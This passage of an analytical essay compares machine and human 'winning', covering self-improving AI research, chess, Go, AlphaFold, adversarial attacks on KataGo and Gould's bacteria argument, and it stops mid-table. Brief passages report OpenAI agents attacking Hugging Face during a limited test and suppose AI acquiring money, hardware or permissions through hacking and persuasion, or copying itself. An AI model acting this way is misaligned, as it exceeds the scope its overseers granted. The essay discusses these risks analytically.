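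Naam applied a milder version of this to AI itself some years before he wrote about teams of agents. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as capable as the team, or 70 percent of the AI's own level. Gwern finds this model baffling, since the AI could produce a mind as capable as itself by copying itself.

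His main reply is that the theorems concern guaranteed, exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Programmers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 locations, because real maps are far from the worst case. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. When even an approximation is too hard, engineers can often change the problem. For example, they can put white lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow.

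Gwern adds that human brains face the same mathematical limits, so a machine only needs better shortcuts than people have. A small advantage can also be enough. A chess player who wins 94 percent of games against a rival will win 99.8 percent of five-game matches, ignoring draws, and an investor who earns one percentage point more each year ends up far richer.

These replies refute the claim that complexity prevents machines from winning by performance. They are less useful for predicting how much a given advantage is worth, because their examples are contests in which even a narrow winner takes the whole prize. A weather forecast that is one percent more accurate is only slightly more useful. Approximate answers are also useless for some problems. A cipher key with 127 of its 128 bits correct will not decrypt a message, and good ciphers are designed to give no hint that a guess was close.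 Gwern points out that intelligence agencies get around even these ciphers by stealing keys or tampering with computers during shipping. An AI that could not break a cipher might therefore still read the message, but it would need access to the world outside its computer, which extra compute alone does not provide.

### AI that speeds up AI research

These diminishing returns might matter less if AI could improve the methods that turn compute into ability. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that a field that needs 18 times as many researchers, as chip-making did, could have them within hours if the researchers were programs and an operator gave them priority on existing hardware. Training that many people would take years.

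Whether the process speeds up depends on two numbers, d and m. Each doubling of software efficiency requires d times as much research as the previous one, because the easy improvements come first. A doubling also lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies research output by m. Each doubling therefore takes d/m times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if m is larger than d.

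If d is 1.5, which is an invented figure, the result depends on m. According to Naam, an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so m = 2. Each doubling would then take 0.75 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take only four times as long as the first. That couldn't continue forever, but the few years before some limit intervened would be dramatic. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, assumes m = 2.6, which would shorten each successive doubling even more.

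Experience so far suggests a much lower m. Naam cites OpenAI data in which token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grows as a power of token use, the exponent is log(1.6) / log(124) ≈ 0.1, and doubling the tokens multiplies experiments by 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07. With m = 1.07 and d = 1.5, each doubling takes 40 percent longer than the last. This estimate of m is crude because experiments need chips as well as researchers, some experiments may be better chosen than before, and many tokens doubtless went to work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Using a wider set of data, Naam estimates that the feedback is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

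Naam is most sceptical about copies of today's models. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, wonders how much that matters while the models are improving so steadily. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). That comparison may be too generous, because AI researchers have to run a new training method to test it, while mathematicians can check a proof without running anything. Genewein and colleagues expect even very fast digital researchers to spend time waiting for ever larger experiments to finish.

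Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

If automation had already set off rapid self-improvement, the effect should be visible in general measures of ability. Single benchmarks are bad at showing it because leading models soon get nearly everything right. Scores also depend on how much a tester spends on each task. Testers often report the score at which further spending stops helping, but METR (2026) notes that there may be no such point, and considers instead fixing a score and finding the lowest cost of reaching it. Progress measured that way has been very fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching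 a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year, although part of that comes from competition between suppliers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with ageing benchmarks by combining many of them and estimating how difficult each one is. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen about 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. It rose about 16 points in the most recent year, almost the same pace, even though AI took over a growing part of the research.

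The index can grow steadily even if AI contributes a lot to progress. According to Naam, Anthropic says that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace, which would mean that progress would have slowed without it. Whether returns to compute appear to be diminishing also depends on the measure used. The index has risen roughly linearly over time, while the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown exponentially, even though both describe many of the same models. Neither measures how much more a model's work is worth to the people who pay for it.

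## Tasks at which specialised machines already win

Nobody disputes that machines have outperformed humans at some individual tasks. Most of these machines could do nothing else, and a 2016 Scientific American blog post, *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, offers a reason. Once people can state a goal precisely, they can build something for that goal alone, without the overhead of supporting other abilities. A hoe digs up roots better than a hand axe but is worse at cutting wood. On this account, machines win at well-defined tasks more because they are specialised than because of how much compute they use.

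### Arithmetic

Until the mid-twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories, insurers and armies paid people to work out tables of numbers. The United States Army funded ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, because it needed accurate artillery tables faster than its human computers could produce them. ENIAC worked out a shell's path in 30 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours.

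The occupation of human computer disappeared within a few decades, although six of the women who had done it became ENIAC's first programmers. By Scientific American's figures, a computer could do 858 trillion eight-digit multiplications in the time the fastest person needed for ten.

### Chess

In 1989, IBM hired three members of the team behind the chess computer Deep Thought to build a machine that would beat Garry Kasparov, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Their machine, Deep Blue, lost its first match against him 4–2 in 1996. The team then doubled the machine's speed with a new chip that could also recognise more patterns on the board, as Murray Campbell, one of the three, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

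Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only one point over six games. Kasparov suspected that human players had helped the machine, which IBM denied, and the company declined a rematch. Leading players drew matches against other programs in 2002 and 2003. By 2006 there was no longer any doubt that computers were stronger. A program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, that year, and one on a phone can now beat any grandmaster.

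Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second and admires human champions for holding out so long. Kasparov must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine. Deep Blue ran at 11.38 billion FLOP/s, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, which is about one 88,000th of Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. That figure excludes the custom chess chips, which did most of the searching but were useless for anything except chess. According to the argument from scale, machines will win when they have more compute than people. At chess, a machine won with much less general computing power because its designers built the whole system for one game.

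Deep Blue could not learn from its defeats, though Engadget's *AIs are better gamers than us, but that's OK* notes that the rules allowed IBM's engineers to adjust the program between games. Deep Blue also could not play draughts or move its own pieces.

Professional chess players now use programs to prepare for opponents and check their games, but they still compete against each other for prize money. Chess has also become more popular, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million registered members in 2025.

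### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A chess game lasts about 80 turns, with some 35 possible moves at each, so there are roughly 35^80 ≈ 10^124 ways to play. A Go game lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 possible moves at each, which gives 250^150 ≈ 10^360. A chess program can also judge roughly who is ahead by counting pieces, whereas all Go stones are worth the same.

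DeepMind set its program AlphaGo the goal of beating a top professional at Go on a full board without a head start. One neural network suggested moves and another predicted the winner. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against versions of itself. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, it evaluated about a thousand times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* records a 5–0 win against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and a 4–1 win against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016.

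Experts had not expected this so soon. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had devised the search method behind the best earlier programs, thought a win on equal terms might take ten more years. It came about a year and a half later. Lee writes in *8 years later* that he expected to win easily. He had studied the games against Fan Hui and judged the program to be about as good as a top amateur, but DeepMind had five more months to train it.

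Lee retired in 2019 and is now a professor. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다* (연, 2026) reports that he called himself someone who lost his job to AI and said there is no need to panic. Most professionals kept playing and changed how they train. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, used to prefer fighting but has tried to play more like the programs, according to 아시아투데이's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*. He warns players against giving up their own style altogether. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that his moves match AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time.

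In July 2026, Shin took a two-stone head start in three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. He won 2–1, but he had said beforehand that beating AI on equal terms was impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Since 1994, biologists have run a contest called CASP every two years. The organisers hand out amino-acid sequences whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and entrants predict the shapes. The main score is

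GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4,

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, while its predecessor had scored below 60 two years earlier. No person could predict these structures unaided, so the relevant comparison is with laboratory equipment, which can take months or years to determine one structure. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

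AlphaFold has not made structural biologists redundant. *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared its predictions directly with laboratory data. Even the predictions with the highest stated confidence had errors about twice as large as those of good experiments, and about 10 percent of these predictions were badly wrong. Biologists now often use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures, though this may be partly because productive laboratories adopted it sooner.

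### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The conditions of a contest can decide who wins it. In the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals while it could see the entire map at once. One of those professionals then beat a version that had to move the camera as people do.

Opponents can also look for weaknesses that ordinary play never exposes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

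The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture. Amateurs beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026 with conventional play.

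KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The old adversary then almost never won, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried stronger defences. The table gives the win rates of the adversaries trained against each version.

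| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

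Giving the undefended version of KataGo about 2,400 times as much search raised its win rate from 3 to 28 percent, but at that setting a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train that version, still won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. They also replaced KataGo's type of network, which is best at local patterns, with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more easily, but ring attacks also beat the transformer.

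*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a design that mixes the two network types, which cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. But that estimate comes from 24 existing games, and the nine-round defence also looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent who would exploit its blind spots. This is another disadvantage of sameness, and more self-play may not remove it.

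A machine can therefore be far better than people on average and still lose reliably to someone who has found the right trick. This is only a little comfort to anyone worried about superhuman systems. Players had used KataGo for about three years without finding the weakness, and discovering it took a large computer. The adversary could also practise as often as it liked against an opponent that never changed.

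### Moravec's paradox

AlphaGo could beat one of the world's best players but had no way to pick up a stone, so during the match in Seoul a programmer named Aja Huang sat opposite Lee and put the program's stones on the board.

Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Walking feels easy because the brain does the difficult part unconsciously.

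In April 2025, the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and most of the robots did not finish. A year later, the winning robot took just over 50 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance.

Machines have improved much less at handling objects. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 tested programs on 50 simulated household tasks that required moving around a home and using two arms. The winning entry earned 26 percent of the available credit, including credit for partly finished tasks. The company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but the robots made frequent mistakes.

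The paradox now applies more to handling unfamiliar objects than to movement in general. A running robot repeats nearly the same motion thousands of times, so engineers can easily train it in simulation. A robot that empties a dishwasher has to handle wet plates, overlapping forks and glasses that break if squeezed too hard, and simulators reproduce contact with such objects poorly.

Whether more hardware will solve this depends on what robots lack. Moravec thought it was mainly computing power, which would support the argument from scale. Many roboticists now blame a shortage of data. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any records of how hard a hand pressed on a plate, so companies have to collect those records in real time, using physical robots or people.

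### People and machines together

After his defeat, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than the player's strength.

Adding a human player to a chess program now gives little advantage over the program alone. Official correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows computer help, and top players now draw almost all their games. A person can improve on a program's choices only by overruling it, and only if doing so corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose a program chooses the wrong move in 10 positions out of 1,000. If a player overrules it 30 times, correcting 8 mistakes and spoiling 22 good moves, the pair makes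 24 mistakes instead of 10. As the program improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves to spoil.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments outside chess and also found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Teams tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

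*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet access to it did not improve doctors' scores much. The doctors had little training in using GPT-4, and the written cases left out the patient, who may need examining or persuading.

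Because specialised machines can be brittle, people still have a role that average scores don't show. A Go player who knows about ring attacks can recognise one early when KataGo can't, so a modest player working with KataGo could probably beat an adversary that defeats KataGo alone. Human supervision is most useful when the person and the machine make different mistakes and an opponent is looking for weaknesses.

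### Many narrow wins and one general one

If specialised machines can win at any well-defined task, people could build a machine for every task. The American government's O*NET database lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. If each machine cost $10 million, a price invented for illustration, building one for every listed task would cost $190 billion, less than half of what technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

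Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a more serious version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to consist of services, each of which does a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might translate, another design a circuit and another check the design for faults. AI research is a collection of such jobs, so services can gradually automate the development of new services. Together they could eventually do almost anything people want done, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, without any single system having general ability and its own goals.

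One objection to the O*NET calculation is that the list of tasks keeps changing. Scientific American's blog post argues that there is hope for people because they keep redefining what they are trying to do. Drexler's scheme would answer this objection, because it compares how fast people can learn a new task with how fast automated developers can produce a service for it. But someone still has to say what the service should achieve, and many O*NET entries, such as advising clients, do not have a goal that anyone could score like a game of Go.

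AI companies have since switched to training one large model on almost everything and adapting it to particular jobs, because what it learns from one subject often helps with another. This can work very well in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution, but no special-purpose mathematics program had come close.

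The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did less well on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize, the test's publisher, provides for every model, and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The weakness was therefore partly in the software around the model, and engineers removed it for this test. It is unclear how often they would have to do the same for other unfamiliar tasks.

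Success is harder to define in advance for open-ended work. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit the view that machines do best when someone else has defined success.

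Drexler was probably wrong about how developers would build AI, but he may be partly right about how people use it. A company that has one instance check a contract and another repair a program is using a general model as a set of services. Keeping each service within its bounds is harder than he hoped. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test with a limited purpose.

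### Income and control after a loss

Losing to a machine affected people's incomes in different ways. Human computers sold the results of calculations, and customers did not care who had produced them, so the occupation vanished once machines were cheaper. Go and chess professionals sell a contest between people, which a program cannot replace however well it plays. Structural biologists lost part of a task to machines and found more to do with the rest of their time. A machine that outperforms people threatens their income when customers want only the result, the machine is cheaper and the task makes up most of the job.

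None of these wins gave a machine control over anyone. IBM retired Deep Blue soon after the match, and the program's skill at chess gave it no way to prevent that. KataGo cannot decide who enters a tournament or what the rules are. The adversarial results also make it risky to assume a system that outperforms humans on average can beat people who have time to study it.

In one respect, the tasks in this section are a poor guide to what winning at other tasks could lead to, because their rules limit the machine to producing moves on a board or a list of coordinates. A machine that was better than everyone at breaking into computers and persuading officials could use those skills to get money, hardware or permissions that its owners had not given it.

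## What it means to say that bacteria have won

If bacteria have won, it is because they outnumber all other organisms, live almost everywhere and will probably outlast humanity. Machines could win in the same way simply because factories keep producing them, whereas a chess program beats people by choosing better moves.

### Gould's case

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, made the best-known case for bacteria in his book *Full House* (1996) and in *Planet of the Bacteria* (1996), an essay for the *Washington Post*. The books he read as a child divided the history of life into ages of invertebrates, fishes, reptiles, mammals and man. Gould thought an age should be named after its most typical form of life, and that by any reasonable criterion every age has been an age of bacteria.

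Gould started with how long bacteria have existed. The fossil record begins with them, at least 3.5 billion years ago. Cells with a nucleus, like those of plants and animals, appear about 1.8 billion years ago, and animals only about 580 million years ago, when five sixths of life's history had passed. He expected bacteria to keep their lead. A nuclear war might kill all people and most large land animals, but he doubted that it could do much harm to bacteria.

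Bacteria also live in more places than anything else, including hot springs, glaciers and rock thousands of feet underground. Some of those in deep rock apparently live without sunlight, getting their energy from hydrogen that forms when water reacts with basalt. Other life depends on bacteria to turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, digest grass for cattle and, together with fungi, break down most of what dies. Gould thought the biosphere could do very well without animals.

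Gould used bacteria to argue against the idea that evolution is a march towards complexity. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so it could only spread towards greater complexity. Gould compares this to a drunkard who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter and always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him on the other side. If he starts at the wall and there is no gutter, his average distance from it after n steps is about √(2n/π) steps, which is 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. Yet he is still more likely to be close to the wall than at any particular distance further out. In the same way, the average creature can become more complex while the most common kind remains a bacterium. The blogger prof-pangaea illustrates the point in *Progress vs. Variation Part II* with ten children, one of whom has ten dollars while the others have nothing, so the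 average is one dollar even though the typical child has none.

### Counting cells

Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998), in *Prokaryotes*, made the first direct estimate of the number of prokaryotes on Earth. Prokaryotes are cells without a nucleus. They include bacteria and archaea, which look similar but have a separate ancestry, and Gould's "bacteria" covers both. For each large habitat, Whitman and colleagues multiplied a typical density of cells by the volume. The top 200 metres of the open ocean, for example, contain

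(7.2 × 10^22 cubic centimetres) × (5 × 10^5 cells per cubic centimetre) = 3.6 × 10^28 cells.

The world has between 4 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^30 bacteria, or about 6 × 10^20 for every person alive. The bacteria inside people, farm animals and termites make up about a millionth of the total.

Gould was therefore right about numbers, but most of these cells are doing very little. More than 90 percent live deep in rock or under the seabed, where Whitman and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the population takes 1,000 to 2,000 years to replace itself. Near the surface of the ocean, this takes 6 to 25 days.

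Gould's figures for the human body have held up less well. He quotes the biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan, who say that bacteria make up 10 percent of a person's dry weight. A 70-kilogram man contains about 28 kilograms of dry matter, so he would be carrying 2.8 kilograms of dried bacteria. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) puts the dry weight at 50 to 100 grams.

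Sender and colleagues also estimated that a person has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells. They traced the popular claim of a ten to one ratio, which the philosophers O'Malley and Dupré had repeated in *Size Doesn't Matter*, to a one-sentence calculation from the 1970s. That calculation applied the density of bacteria in the colon, about 10^11 per gram, to a whole litre of gut. But the stomach and small intestine contain very few bacteria, and the colon holds only about 0.4 litres. The new estimate reflects this smaller volume and a slightly lower density. A bowel movement removes a quarter to a third of the colon's contents, which can leave a person with more human cells than bacteria.

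The result also depends on what counts as a human cell. Blood cells and the cells that produce them make up about 90 percent of the human total, and most are red blood cells, which have no nucleus. Without them, bacteria again outnumber human cells by more than ten to one.

### Weighing life

Gould thought it plausible, though unproven, that bacteria outweigh all other life combined, including forests, because drilling had begun to find so many of them underground. Two years later, Whitman and colleagues estimated that prokaryotes contain 350 to 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 60 to 100 percent as much as plants. The largest share, 303 billion tonnes, was in sediment under the sea, and many of their measurements came from parts of the Pacific. Using an earlier estimate of 56 billion tonnes for the same sediment would have lowered their total to between 100 and 300 billion.

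Later evidence counts against Gould. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published a survey, *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, in 2018. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, which uses their data, puts the total carbon in all life at about 550 gigatonnes, with about 450 of them in plants. Bar-On and his colleagues attribute about 77 to bacteria and archaea. Animals, including people, have only about 2.

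Much of a tree is dead wood, however. The same article on the origin of life treats 90 percent of plant carbon as non-living, which would leave 45 gigatonnes in living plant tissue and put bacteria ahead. *The Woody Planet* attributes 70 percent of plant mass to stems and trunks. Excluding those would leave 135 gigatonnes and keep plants ahead. *The sizes of life* instead sorts life by body size and finds most of the mass at the extremes, in microbes and trees. Its estimate for the smallest organisms could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

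Bacteria win by number and duration, and probably lose by mass. They also win by range of habitats, though Gould overstated some of his examples. He reports communities of bacteria growing at about 250 °C in a pressurised laboratory chamber, while Whitman and colleagues put the limit for such life near 125 °C.

### Other measures of success

Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, answered Gould in *Human Chauvinism* (1997), a review of *Full House*. He agreed that ranking animals by how much they resemble people is vanity, but he thought Gould had dismissed progress by choosing a poor definition of it. Dawkins calls evolution progressive when a lineage accumulates features that suit it better to its way of life. Predators and prey, for instance, can drive each other to evolve sharper senses and faster legs over millions of years. By this measure, the cheetah's ancestors made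 a great deal of progress, although cheetahs are now rare.

In *Dawkins vs. Gould*, the philosopher Sterelny makes a different objection, which he takes partly from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Gould's drunkard walks beside a wall that never moves. Sterelny replies that for perhaps two billion years there was also an upper wall, because a prokaryotic cell can only become so large and complicated. Evolution removed that wall by producing cells with nuclei, and later removed others by producing bodies with specialised cells and then societies. Each step made new kinds of organism possible. Sterelny accepts that bacteria are the most numerous organisms and have the most varied chemistry, but he considers this "not the whole truth".

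*The Accidental Creationist* (Beliefnet, 2002), an essay by one of Gould's critics, acknowledges that he allowed in *Full House* that both the greatest and the average complexity of life may have grown. He thought this growth was fundamentally random, so he denied that it was progress. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which facts should be called "success", so counting cells cannot settle it.

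Gould sometimes claimed that bacteria are more than abundant. Emerson's *A Newfound Respect for the Microbial World* quotes a 1997 interview in which Gould says of bacteria that "they rule the world". Ruling requires control, and his evidence does not show that bacteria have it. People could not live without bacteria, but that dependence does not amount to control, since people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it.

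Neither people nor bacteria control the other group as a whole. A doctor can kill an infection with antibiotics, but nobody could clear bacteria from the soil or the sea.

People also show that a species can change the world without being abundant. *Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) reports that humans make up about 0.01 percent of the mass of living things, yet have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since the beginning of agriculture.

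### Machines by the same measures

Processors overtook people in number long ago. Nobody counts how many are in use, but Arm, a British company, designs the processors in most phones and many appliances. It told investors in 2023 that its customers had shipped more than 250 billion chips and were shipping about 30 billion a year. If each chip stays in use for five years, about 150 billion chips with Arm's designs alone are in use, or 18 for every person.

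Most of these chips do simple jobs, such as timing a washing machine. By Gould's reasoning, this is the age of the cheap controller chip, just as it is the age of bacteria, and the chips that run AI are a rare and recent exception. The AI chips in operation have the computing power of 16 million H100s, or one for every 520 people. Gould's preference for the typical case doesn't help here, because someone who worries about what machines may do to people is worried about the most capable ones, and the existence of 150 billion controllers should neither ease that worry nor add to it.

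Elhacham and colleagues compared the mass of human-made objects with the mass of life. They counted solid, inanimate things still in use, such as buildings, roads and machines, and excluded water from both totals. In 1900 these objects weighed 3 percent as much as all living things. Their mass has since doubled about every 20 years, and the researchers estimate that it passed the mass of life, about 1,100 gigatonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. The world now adds 30 gigatonnes a year, which is more than the combined body weight of all people every week.

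The date when human-made mass overtakes the mass of living things depends on what is counted. Including demolished buildings and other waste makes it earlier, 2013, and including the water in living things makes it later, 2037. Under any of these definitions, most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, so outweighing life seems a poor measure of winning.

Machines are a small part of human-made mass. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) puts the world's 1.3 billion cars at about 2 gigatonnes, nearly five times the weight of all people but only about 0.2 percent of that mass. AI hardware weighs far less. If every H100-equivalent in operation were a real H100 in an eight-chip server of about 130 kilograms, the servers would weigh about 260,000 tonnes in total, as much as five million people.

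Cars do better when the measure is movement, calculated as mass multiplied by distance travelled. Their total for a year is about the same as that of all living things combined. Prokaryotes weigh about 100 times as much as cars, but they move so slowly that their total is less than 1/800 of that of cars. Although cars match all living things on this measure, people still decide where almost every car goes.

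Abundance can also be measured in information. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) treats the reading of DNA in living cells as processing and estimates its speed at more than 10^24 operations a second. That is at least 25 times the peak rate of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, though the comparison has little meaning because reading a gene and multiplying two numbers are different jobs. If the chips' combined capacity keeps doubling every 8.7 months, it will reach 10^24 operations a second in spring 2029. The estimate also counts every copy of every genome, but a trillion identical bacteria do not contain a trillion times the information in one, just as a million instances of a model contain no more knowledge than one instance.

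### Reproduction without people

The comparison with bacteria is weakest on persistence, the trait that impressed Gould most. In warm broth, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes. One cell that kept this up for a day would have 2^72 ≈ 5 × 10^21 descendants, weighing several thousand tonnes in total. The broth would run out long before then, but a bacterium that has food needs nothing else to make another.

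Unlike bacteria, computer chips cannot reproduce themselves. A factory for advanced processors costs roughly $20 billion and depends on lenses, gases, chemicals and spare parts from suppliers in many countries, all of which employ people. If everyone disappeared tomorrow, most power stations would stop within days or weeks, and so would the data centres. Bacteria would lose only the tiny fraction of their population that lives in human bodies.

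Butler argued in *Erewhon* that machines might reproduce by means of people, just as red clover reproduces by means of bumblebees. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system because it needs them. The comparison is good up to a point, since many successful species depend on others. But people, unlike bumblebees, can collectively decide to stop helping. Whether they would stop buying machines in practice depends on what the machines earn for their owners.

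Software resembles bacteria more than hardware does, because it can copy itself. In 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread from computer to computer faster than he had intended and reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. But it could spread only to computers that people had already built. An AI model that copied itself would face the same limit, though there are far more computers today. If such copies varied and the ones best at spreading became more common, natural selection would be acting on them much as it does on bacteria.

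Machines might eventually run mines, factories and power stations by themselves, which would give them the kind of persistence that Gould admired. That persistence would not come from their numbers, since billions of controller chips have not brought machines any closer to it.

### Why large numbers need not displace anyone

Ecologists have a standard way to work out when one population drives out another. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the equations independently in the 1920s. Let N1 and N2 be the sizes of two populations, r1 and r2 their growth rates when there is plenty of room, and K1 and K2 the numbers that the environment would support if each lived alone. Then

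dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2) / K1),

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + a21 × N1) / K2).

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the populations change. The coefficient a12 measures how much an extra member of population 2 slows population 1's growth, compared with an extra member of population 1. It is 1 if both populations need the same things in the same amounts, and 0 if they need nothing in common. Ecologists call this shared need "niche overlap."

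Suppose that population 2 has settled at K2 and population 1 is small. The growth rate of population 1 per member is then

r1 × (1 − a12 × K2 / K1),

which is negative when K1 is less than a12 × K2. In that case population 1 shrinks until it is gone. The number of competitors, K2, never appears in this condition on its own. It always comes multiplied by the overlap.

The table assumes that population 1 has almost no effect on population 2, so that population 2 reaches K2 whatever happens.

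| K2 / K1 | Overlap, a12 | a12 × K2 / K1 | Final size of population 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
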